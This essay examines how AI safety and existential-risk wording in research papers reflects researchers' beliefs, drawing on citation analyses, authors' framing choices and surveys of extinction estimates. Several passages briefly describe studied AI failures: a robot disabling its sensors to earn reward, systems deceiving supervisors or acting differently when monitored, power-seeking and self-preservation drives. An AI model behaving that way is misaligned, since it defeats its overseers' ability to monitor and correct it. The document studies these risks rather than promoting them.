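Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. Across all the generative AI papers, other researchers cited the companies' work more often than the universities'.

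| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

In safety research too, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the universities. The companies' most-cited safety work is on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities are much stronger in ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues searched the papers for certain risks of systems in use, such as misinformation and medical errors, and found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with them. They also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities.

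If researchers pick up vocabulary from what they read and cite, a few companies could strongly influence the words they use. But the citation totals depend heavily on individual papers. Strauss and colleagues say their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

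A frequently cited paper doesn't necessarily change its field's direction. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a guest post on a University of Hong Kong blog, compares citation with disruption, measured by an index that is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the sources it built on. Papers with industry authors were more likely to be among the most cited, but purely academic papers had about a 10% chance of being in the top tenth for disruption, compared with about 8% for the others.

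Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to what they call "x-risk" ideology. They point out that alignment research has roots in the philosophy of existential risk. That history is accurate, but their data don't measure the ideology. Their definition of alignment includes making systems functional and helpful, which any company selling a product would want. A company could therefore publish many of the same papers whether its staff feared extinction or only wanted a better chatbot.

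### What a citation can show

A citation shows that an author knew of a work, or at least copied its details from another reference list, but not that they shared its view of risk. Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* was one of the four most-cited works in CSET's cluster on AI risk. Toner and Acharya think many authors probably cited it only for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that machines find abstract reasoning easier than seeing or walking. OpenAI's paper on following instructions is also cited often, probably mostly because authors are expected to credit the source of a training method they use. Authors also cite works to criticize them, or as a courtesy to a colleague or likely reviewer.

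*What holds AI safety together* uses co-authorship rather than citations because it is harder to tell from a citation what the citing researcher thinks of the work. Co-authorship shows that people worked together, but it commits them only to what the paper says. Two people can agree about an interpretability experiment while one expects a catastrophe and the other thinks the idea is silly.

Citations could still help test whether ideas about catastrophe entered machine learning. A researcher could measure the share of papers at the main venues each year that cite any work on a fixed list, which might include *Superintelligence*. Reading the sentence around each citation would show whether authors give catastrophic risk as a reason for their work, dispute it, or mention it in passing. None of these network studies did this.

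A fall in citations to books such as Bostrom's would be hard to interpret, because once a field has technical papers of its own, authors tend to cite those instead of the books that inspired them. A researcher who cited Bostrom in 2016 might cite a recent paper on deceptive models today, with the same worry in mind.

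## Why authors and institutions chose their words

A few authors have explained why they chose their wording, which word counts and citation links don't show. Others have described the same research to different audiences, so anyone can compare the versions.

### Accidents instead of superintelligence

In the introduction to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explained why they preferred to write about practical problems with current techniques. Public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that including them could make the discussion too speculative and imprecise, as some critics had complained. They also expected the practical problems to matter more as systems became more capable.

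Their main example is a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for finding no mess, it might disable its own vision. A researcher with no opinion about extinction can work on this problem, but it resembles Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator. In both cases, the machine follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

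The authors plausibly chose their words for precision. They were hardly hiding the worry about superintelligence, since they mention it openly. But their remark about critics suggests that they also had sceptical readers in mind.

Four years later, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four possible reasons:

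- Human survival involves so many people, present and future, that a single researcher can hardly take it on as a goal.
- Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most of the relevant research also applies to smaller problems, and authors tend to explain it through those because they are more concrete.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, which puts some academics off.

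Authors who explain their research through smaller problems are being precise, while those who avoid a subject because it sounds like science fiction are protecting their reputations. If authors have no custom of discussing any harm from their work, we can't infer their view of extinction from their silence about it.

These are Critch and Krueger's guesses about other researchers, who may have had other reasons. Their claim about research agendas is also narrower than it sounds, since their own list of related agendas includes *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, from 2014, so technical authors had at least written about something close to the subject.

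Critch and Krueger also treat poor discussion of existential risk as a danger in itself, because people might stop taking the subject seriously after too many false alarms or come to associate it with one political side. They cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. They recommend checking whether AI researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views to each other and to the public. If AI researchers hold back to avoid seeming alarmist, their papers will understate how worried they are.

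### The same problems for different readers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest case of deliberate caution. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. *Unsolved Problems* sorts research into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. Its examples include self-driving cars that misread stop signs and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

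Hendrycks explained the wording in a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He wrote that the authors had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", they had left existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and thought that research agendas devoted only to AGI would never attract that many. He planned to win people over with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. He added that he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behaviour) helps to reduce existential risks.

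Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) went over many of the same problems in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post for readers who already took existential risk seriously. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about the subject write. They explained that much of the academic audience for the 2021 paper "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

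The table compares the reasons the 2021 paper gives for four problems with the reasons in the newsletter comment or the forum post.

| Problem | Reason given to machine learning researchers | Reason given to readers concerned about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | Warns operators of hazards and flags new kinds of misuse | Helps catch engineered microorganisms and rogue AI systems |
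| Making models honest | Helps people monitor a model | Helps prevent a model from hiding its plans until nobody can stop it |
| Power-seeking | An unintended goal that researchers could try to detect and reduce | Could permanently disempower humanity |
| Clarifying values | Helps people correct flawed objectives | Makes it less likely that humanity locks in bad values |

The 2021 paper was less bland than it looks in the middle column. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that advanced systems might learn to deceive the people supervising them, and described simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while being monitored. Readers familiar with the debate would have recognised the worry.

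A search for "existential risk" in titles and abstracts would have missed Hendrycks's 2021 paper. It would have found *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which uses the same four areas and offers a worksheet for describing how a safety paper bears on existential risk. The newsletter comment links each problem in the 2021 paper to existential risk, though the abstracts alone would suggest that Hendrycks became concerned in 2022.

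Hendrycks could also name the risk without calling it likely. He and Mazeika describe existential risk from AI as something people often consider improbable, mention estimates below 10% for the next century, and argue that a risk of that size still deserves attention. The 2022 paper is more explicit than the 2021 one, but this doesn't show that Hendrycks had become more pessimistic.

Hendrycks published his reasons where other safety researchers would read them, so "concealment" is too strong a word for this. The problems also mattered apart from superintelligence, since a car that misreads a stop sign can kill someone. But precision can't fully explain the wording, because he says the authors chose it partly to avoid putting readers off.

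### What researchers thought of the arguments

Hendrycks's view of his readers fits the results of a small pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates 2022). They showed eight introductions to AI safety to randomly selected authors from the three main venues in 2021. Between 28 and 30 researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

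The researchers' favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Steinhardt. They least liked an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by Joseph Carlsmith called *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. They repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, a lack of empirical evidence, and a focus on fears or existential risk, and generally preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. Gates notes that Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces are popular among effective altruists, who often worry about existential risk, so a text that appeals to them can still annoy machine learning researchers.

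The study can't show how much of the dislike was due to existential risk itself, because the texts also differed in length, format, author and technical detail. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time explaining AI risk, so an article on a different subject might have won. Gates's own talk was among the eight and tied for second overall, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

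The sample was also small, at 28 readers. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, so small differences between neighbouring texts could easily be due to chance.

A better experiment would give every participant the same research paper but include a paragraph about extinction in only half of the copies. Participants would also decide whether to accept or reject the paper, because people who dislike an introductory essay might still accept sound research that mentions the same worry. The pilot suggests that authors had some reason to expect a cool reception, but not that reviewers would have rejected their papers for mentioning existential risk.

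The researchers did not reject the whole subject, since an essay by Sam Bowman urging language-processing researchers to engage with AI safety tied with Gates's talk for second place. Authors who wanted to persuade their colleagues could therefore talk about safety, but had more reason to be careful about how they presented extinction.

### A new name for an old failure

Authors can change their terms without playing down catastrophe. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first released *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, often missing the coin, because it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

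The researchers originally called this an "objective robustness failure", but had changed the term to "goal misgeneralization" by the time the paper appeared at ICML in 2022. A footnote records the change without explaining it.

The first version of the paper had already warned, in its broader impact statement, that capable agents with the wrong objectives "could be catastrophic". For the version at a major conference, the authors added a passage on AGI safety to the introduction, warning that highly advanced systems might seek power, deceive their operators and eventually disempower humanity. If they had been trying to look respectable, they would probably have toned down the danger instead.

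jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also used the old term, "objective robustness", when they posted *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* on LessWrong, where readers were used to discussing extinction, so the term wasn't a way to hide concern about it.

The conference version was also more exact. In the first version, Langosco and colleagues had treated an agent's goal informally and called for a more rigorous definition. They supplied one in 2022. Let τ be a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through. They compare how probable τ would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal, *p*ₐ(τ), with how probable it would be if it came from a mere device following fixed rules with no goal, *p*ᵈ(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

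*p*ₐ(τ) > *p*ᵈ(τ).

An agent that gets stuck against a wall also earns little reward, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal. The definition separates that kind of incompetence from the competent pursuit of the wrong goal. It is therefore reasonable to think the authors chose the new term for precision, though they don't confirm this.

Other researchers took up the name. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper with further examples, calls the failure "a plausible mechanism for catastrophic risk from powerful AI systems". It also acknowledges that many of the examples were built to show the failure, so they reveal little about how often it happens in practice. Its authors could mention catastrophe and still be exact about what their experiments showed.

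The abstract of Langosco and colleagues' conference paper doesn't mention AGI, catastrophe or disempowerment. A search limited to titles and abstracts would miss the paper's warning, which is on the second page.

### Why the 2023 statement said "extinction"

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation directed by Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement calling for making the "risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Its signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies.

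Hendrycks explained the choice of words to the journalist Will Douglas Heaven in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. He compared "existential risk" to a Rorschach test, because people would have read different things into it. The organisers chose "extinction" to be clear, although many of them were also concerned about other risks.

Critch and Krueger had focused on extinction in 2020 for similar reasons. They thought it was more concrete than other global catastrophes, and that people broadly agreed on the importance of human survival. They left out futures in which humanity survives but never flourishes, partly to avoid debating what such a future would look like. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes some of those futures, so they used "existential" more narrowly than he did.

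Hendrycks thus helped choose softer language than "existential risk" in 2021 and starker language in 2023. The different purposes of the two texts could explain this without any change in his beliefs. The 2021 paper was meant to recruit researchers to technical problems, while the 2023 statement was a public appeal for political attention. Counting "existential risk" would miss the statement, while counting "extinction" would include it but miss the other dangers that worried its organisers.

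### Names chosen by institutions

Governments have changed the vocabulary too. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Although the name no longer included "safety", the institute's remit still included several potentially catastrophic risks, and it moved further from AI ethics.

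The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and excessive regulation, and said the centre would support innovation while protecting national security. His explanation is better evidence of the government's attitude to regulation than of whether its researchers had become less worried about catastrophe.

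Name changes can also affect searches of research papers. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Anyone who measures safety research funding by searching acknowledgements for the old name will find fewer recent papers, even if the foundation supports as many as before.

Conferences influence authors' words less visibly, through the subject areas they offer for submissions. ICLR's 2025 heading for safety also covers fairness and privacy, so submitting a paper under it is weak evidence that its authors consider themselves safety researchers, and even weaker evidence that they fear human extinction.

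### Caution or precision

The case for precision is strongest when a paper reports a narrow result. A video game experiment can show that an agent learned the wrong goal, but not that AI will disempower humanity. Even a reviewer who feared extinction could reasonably ask the authors to cut a long discussion of it.

But authors can be precise and still say why a result matters. Medical researchers often begin a paper about cells in a dish by saying how many people die of the disease they study, even though the experiment doesn't treat any patients. Machine learning authors could mention extinction in the same way. Those who worry about it but don't mention it may expect readers to find the connection too speculative, or they may be following the custom of their field. Many others don't mention it because they aren't worried about it.

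Authors can also face the opposite pressure and write "safety" to please reviewers and funders. Most of the recorded cases of caution come from researchers trying to interest a sceptical field, and someone applying to a safety fund may have different incentives.

These cases can't show how common either motive is, because we know about them only where authors explained themselves or wrote about the subject more than once, which most authors never do. Hendrycks also contributed to four of the texts, so much of the evidence reflects one person's strategy. A published paper looks the same whether its author deleted a sentence about extinction or never thought of writing one. To learn what share of concerned authors mention their concern (the disclosure rate), researchers would need to select papers without regard to their wording and then ask the authors what they believe.

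## Surveys of what researchers believe

The most direct way to find out whether researchers expect a catastrophe is to ask them. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have appeared since. The latest figures in the series are therefore from 2023, three years ago.

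### Probabilities of extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The team emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at the three main venues, two broader AI conferences or a leading journal. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. The team reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%).

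The survey asked respondents to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions that asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

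| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Range of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points wide |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points wide |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 20 points wide |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

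The second row shows how much the wording matters. Losing control of AI is one way for AI to cause extinction, so the probability in the second row can't be higher than in the first. Yet the mean is 3.2 points higher, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause seems to make the outcome easier to believe.

The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers aren't estimates of literal extinction alone. This makes the wording close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes.

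### Changes between surveys

The 2016 survey had a population of 1,634 researchers, according to Critch and Krueger. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%, according to the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The first two surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
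| Mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving them at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The fall from 48% to 38% is too large to be chance, but it may not show that researchers became less worried. The mean answer to the first direct question barely changed, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions and added four venues. The new venues probably don't explain the fall, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had views very similar to everyone else's.

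In a separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found a lower median for extremely bad outcomes, 2% (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the 2019 survey reworded many of the questions, so comparing it with the other surveys can't show whether concern dipped and then recovered or the wording changed the answers.

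### What worries researchers most

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam read the answers and did most of the sorting by topic. The results, published in 2025, cover 3,718 answers.

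Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, or about 126, ranking sixteenth. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9% and misinformation with 8.8%. Only 1.4% of answers expressed no worry.

The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew the categories. Alignment and control had its own label (4.0%), as did advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The safety label (1.6%) included an answer warning that AGI was approaching before people were ready "in terms of safety". The labels add up to about 137%, so some answers must have had more than one. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment together therefore cover at most 10.4% of answers, which is about three times the headline figure but still a small minority.

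The results differ from those of AI Impacts mainly because the surveys asked different kinds of questions. Someone may think that AI is almost certain to flood elections with false videos and has a 10% chance of ending humanity. This person might well write "fake videos" when asked for their biggest worry and leave out extinction, but would say 10% if asked for its probability.

Other worries show the same gap. Grace and colleagues also listed 11 possible dangers and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. The table compares some of their results with the nearest topics in the UCL survey.

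| Danger | AI Impacts, asked directly | UCL, open question |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% substantial or extreme concern | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% substantial or extreme concern | 1.9% |
| Economic inequality | 71% substantial or extreme concern | 3.8% |
| Extinction or similar | 38–51% gave at least a 10% probability | 3.4% |

The topics don't match exactly, and a probability isn't the same as a level of concern. But few people would conclude from the second row that 98% of researchers don't care about manipulation. If researchers in the two samples held similar views, at least 35% would put the probability of extinction at 10% or more but not mention it when answering the open question.

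Karanam's data therefore support the claim that researchers rarely think of extinction first, but don't show that the other 97% are unconcerned about it.

The AI Impacts questions have the opposite weakness, because they bring up the subject. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%. Some of them may have formed an opinion only because they were asked.

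The open question is probably the better guide to what researchers write in their papers. Authors choose what to mention in an abstract, much as the UCL respondents chose what to mention in their answers, and nobody asks them for a probability of extinction. Extinction could therefore be rare in abstracts even if half the authors would give it a 10% chance when asked.

### Believing an idea without knowing its name

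Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. (*P(doom)* is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those invited. Most invitees were NeurIPS authors. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study.

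Field asked respondents how well they knew alignment, scalable oversight and two more specialised ideas from safety research. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is the proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

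| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and many others had at least heard of it. The abstract incorrectly says that only 21% had heard of it.

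Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents expected roughly what the theory predicts without being familiar with its name. A keyword count would miss their belief, because they would be unlikely to use the term in a paper.

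The respondents' views of catastrophe were also more mixed than a label like "worried" or "sceptical" suggests. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These respondents may think that the danger deserves attention but that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

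Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others expected it to act as an agent with drives of its own. The first group was less familiar with safety research, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence could also run the other way, since worried people may read more about safety. The ten or so safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than the rest, could have produced a good part of the correlation.

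Field also had each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rate the same statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's minds. The warnings might have had more effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, but a short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage.

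### The researchers who didn't answer

About 85% of the people who received the 2023 AI Impacts survey didn't respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate how common worry is. Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome, and suppose that such people were *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. The true share would then be

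*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

If *s* is 38% and *k* is 3, the true share would be 17%, which is a large correction but would still mean that about one researcher in six holds the view.

Around 1,030 people, or 5.6% of the invited researchers whose addresses worked, gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. This share is a minimum that doesn't require any guess about *k*, because it holds even if everyone who didn't respond would have given a lower number.

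The true figure is probably much higher than this minimum. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction. The median of 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject is also reassuring, because they had little reason to take part out of concern. (One table in Grace and colleagues' preprint suggests that 71% of those who had thought about it a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than 10%. That can't be right if the group's median was 5%, as another table has it.)

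Sceptics may still have skipped the survey for other reasons. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so. Twelve replied, and two of them were worried about the consequences of such research. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common that reason is.

The UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts, which also criticises how the UCL team selected its sample. AI Impacts runs the competing survey, so it isn't neutral, but a rate that low leaves more room for bias in either direction.

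The effect of self-selection can be large. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the first AI Impacts extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' figure. The audience wasn't a sample of AI researchers, and the question differed slightly, so self-selection accounts for only part of the gap.

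### Beliefs beside the publication record

Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, but only about one paper in 550 at the three main venues has been mainly about a catastrophic topic. Researchers specialise, and most people who consider a problem serious still work on something else, so the gap doesn't mean that large numbers of them are hiding their worries.

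Another part of the AI Impacts survey supports this explanation. Grace and colleagues described Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system may pursue a badly specified goal with disastrous results. Fifty-four percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 30% thought it was less valuable.

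The timing of the surveys is more informative. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in October 2023, when much of the work behind the 2024 jump in frontier-safety papers must already have been under way. Between the two surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of extinction didn't change.

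If a general rise in fear of extinction had caused the jump in safety papers, that rise would probably have shown up by then. But the share of 2022 respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a few per cent of researchers could have become alarmed, and written many of the new safety papers, without visibly changing the results. The missing 2024 results would help show whether opinion changed later.

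Support for safety research did rise, but before the growth in publications. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, when frontier safety still made up less than 1% of papers. That rise could have contributed to the later growth in publications. However, the question defined safety research broadly enough to include interpretability, formal verification and policy, so respondents could want more of it without expecting a catastrophe.

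New researchers entering the field could also raise average concern, since veterans seem less worried. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% of those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have changed a lot in three years, but the size of the change is uncertain because stopping frontier development is a different question from which speed would be most hopeful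 for AI as a whole.

Researchers also state such beliefs outside their papers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Comparing each person's answers with that person's papers would be a better test than comparing averages. Grace and colleagues came closest when they looked up the citation counts and careers of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't, but they did this to check for bias and didn't examine what the papers said. Field collected no personal information, and Karanam compares academics with people in industry but doesn't compare answers with publications. These results therefore can't show whether the researchers who gave high probabilities of extinction are the ones writing the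 safety papers.

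## What a vocabulary trend can show about belief

The share of papers that use a phrase such as "existential risk" depends on who writes the papers, how many of those authors worry about catastrophe, and how often the worried authors say so in print. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that researchers changed their minds, unless there is reason to think the other two factors stayed the same.

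### The inference as an equation

Suppose authors fall into groups. For group *i*, let *w*ᵢ be its share of all papers, *c*ᵢ the share of its papers that come from concerned authors, and *d*ᵢ its disclosure rate, the share of those papers that use the phrase. If unconcerned authors never use the phrase, the share of all papers containing it is

*P* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

This treats each paper as if it had one author with one opinion. Anyone applying it to real papers would have to decide whose concern counts, such as the first author's.

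To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose that insiders, who have long worked on AI safety, write 60% of the papers in a small field. Concerned authors write 90% of the insiders' papers, and 40% of those use the phrase. Outsiders write the other 40% of the field's papers. Concerned authors write 30% of the outsiders' papers, and 10% of those use the phrase. Insiders' papers with the phrase then make up 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 21.6% of the field's papers, and outsiders' make up 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.2%, for a total of 22.8%.

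Some years later, only about 8.0% of papers contain the phrase. The table gives three hypothetical histories that could lead to this figure. The outsiders' 30% and 10% do not change in any of them.

| | Insiders' share of papers | Insiders concerned | Concerned insiders who say so | Papers with the phrase | All papers by concerned authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 60% | 90% | 40% | 22.8% | 66% |
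| Outsiders arrive | 15% | 90% | 40% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Insiders go quiet | 60% | 90% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 66% |
| Insiders stop worrying | 60% | 28% | 40% | 8.0% | 29% |

Each of these histories would produce the same fall from 22.8% to 8.0%, but only the last involves anyone changing their mind.

In the history in which outsiders arrive, the share of papers with the phrase falls only because the mix of authors changes, which is called a composition effect. If the field also grew from 100 papers to 1,000, insiders' papers would increase from 60 to 150 and outsiders' from 40 to 850. The number of papers with the phrase would rise from about 23 to about 80, while their share would fall by almost two-thirds. A reader might infer spreading alarm from the numbers or fading alarm from the shares, although no author's thinking or writing had changed.

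The share of papers that use the phrase can fall while both groups become more worried. Suppose that, as the outsiders arrive, concern rises from 90% to 95% among insiders and from 30% to 50% among outsiders. The share would still fall to about 10%, because outsiders rarely use the phrase and now write most of the papers.

Anyone who knows which group wrote each paper can remove the composition effect. Let *r*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ be the rate at which group *i* uses the phrase. The change in the overall share then splits exactly into two parts,

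Δ*P* = Σ *w̄*ᵢΔ*r*ᵢ + Σ *r̄*ᵢΔ*w*ᵢ,

where the bars mark averages of the two years. The first sum comes from changes within groups and the second from changes in the groups' sizes. When outsiders arrive, the first sum is zero. When insiders go quiet or stop worrying, the second is zero.

But separating *r* into concern and disclosure takes evidence from outside the papers, because the papers' wording depends only on the product of the two. Insiders who use the phrase in 36% of their papers could be 90% concerned and fairly reticent, or 40% concerned and very outspoken.

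The composition of the real field has changed, since the share of safety papers with a tie to a safety organisation fell from five in nine in 2019 to 16% in 2026. Nobody knows how often authors with or without such a tie mention catastrophe. At the invented rates of 36% for papers with a tie and 3% for the rest, the share of safety papers using the phrase would have fallen from 21% to 8%. Over the same years, safety papers grew from 0.3% to 8.3% of papers accepted at the main venues, so the phrase would have become more common in machine learning as a whole, rising from about 0.06% of papers to about 0.7%, even as it became less common in safety research.

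### When unconcerned authors use the phrase too

The assumption that unconcerned authors never use the phrase is false, since the papers on existential risk that Bareis and colleagues reviewed include several that attack the idea. If *u*ᵢ is the rate at which a group's unconcerned authors use the phrase, the equation becomes

*P* = Σ *w*ᵢ[*c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ].

A rise of one percentage point in a group's concern now changes its use of the phrase by only *d*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ points. If concerned and unconcerned authors use the phrase equally often, this difference is zero and we can't infer anything about their beliefs from the count.

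For "extinction" or "loss of control", *u* is probably well below *d*. For "safety", which has many uses unrelated to catastrophe, the two could be close. So the broad terms that give researchers large, steady counts are probably the least informative about belief. The rare phrases are more informative, but chance affects their counts more.

### What each explanation predicts

A fall in risk language has at least five plausible explanations, and most of them, in reverse, could also explain a rise. They all predict the same overall trend, so only evidence on which their predictions differ can distinguish them.

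| Explanation of the fall | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Authors changed their minds | The same people give lower probabilities of catastrophe when asked again |
| Newcomers outnumber earlier authors | The fall disappears when the count includes only authors who were already publishing |
| Authors moved to other topics | The phrase stays as common as before within each topic |
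| The audience or funding changed | The same author mentions the risk to some readers and leaves it out for others, and the break comes when the readers or funders change |
| The risk became too familiar to state | Authors leave it out among colleagues who share the worry, but still explain it to strangers |

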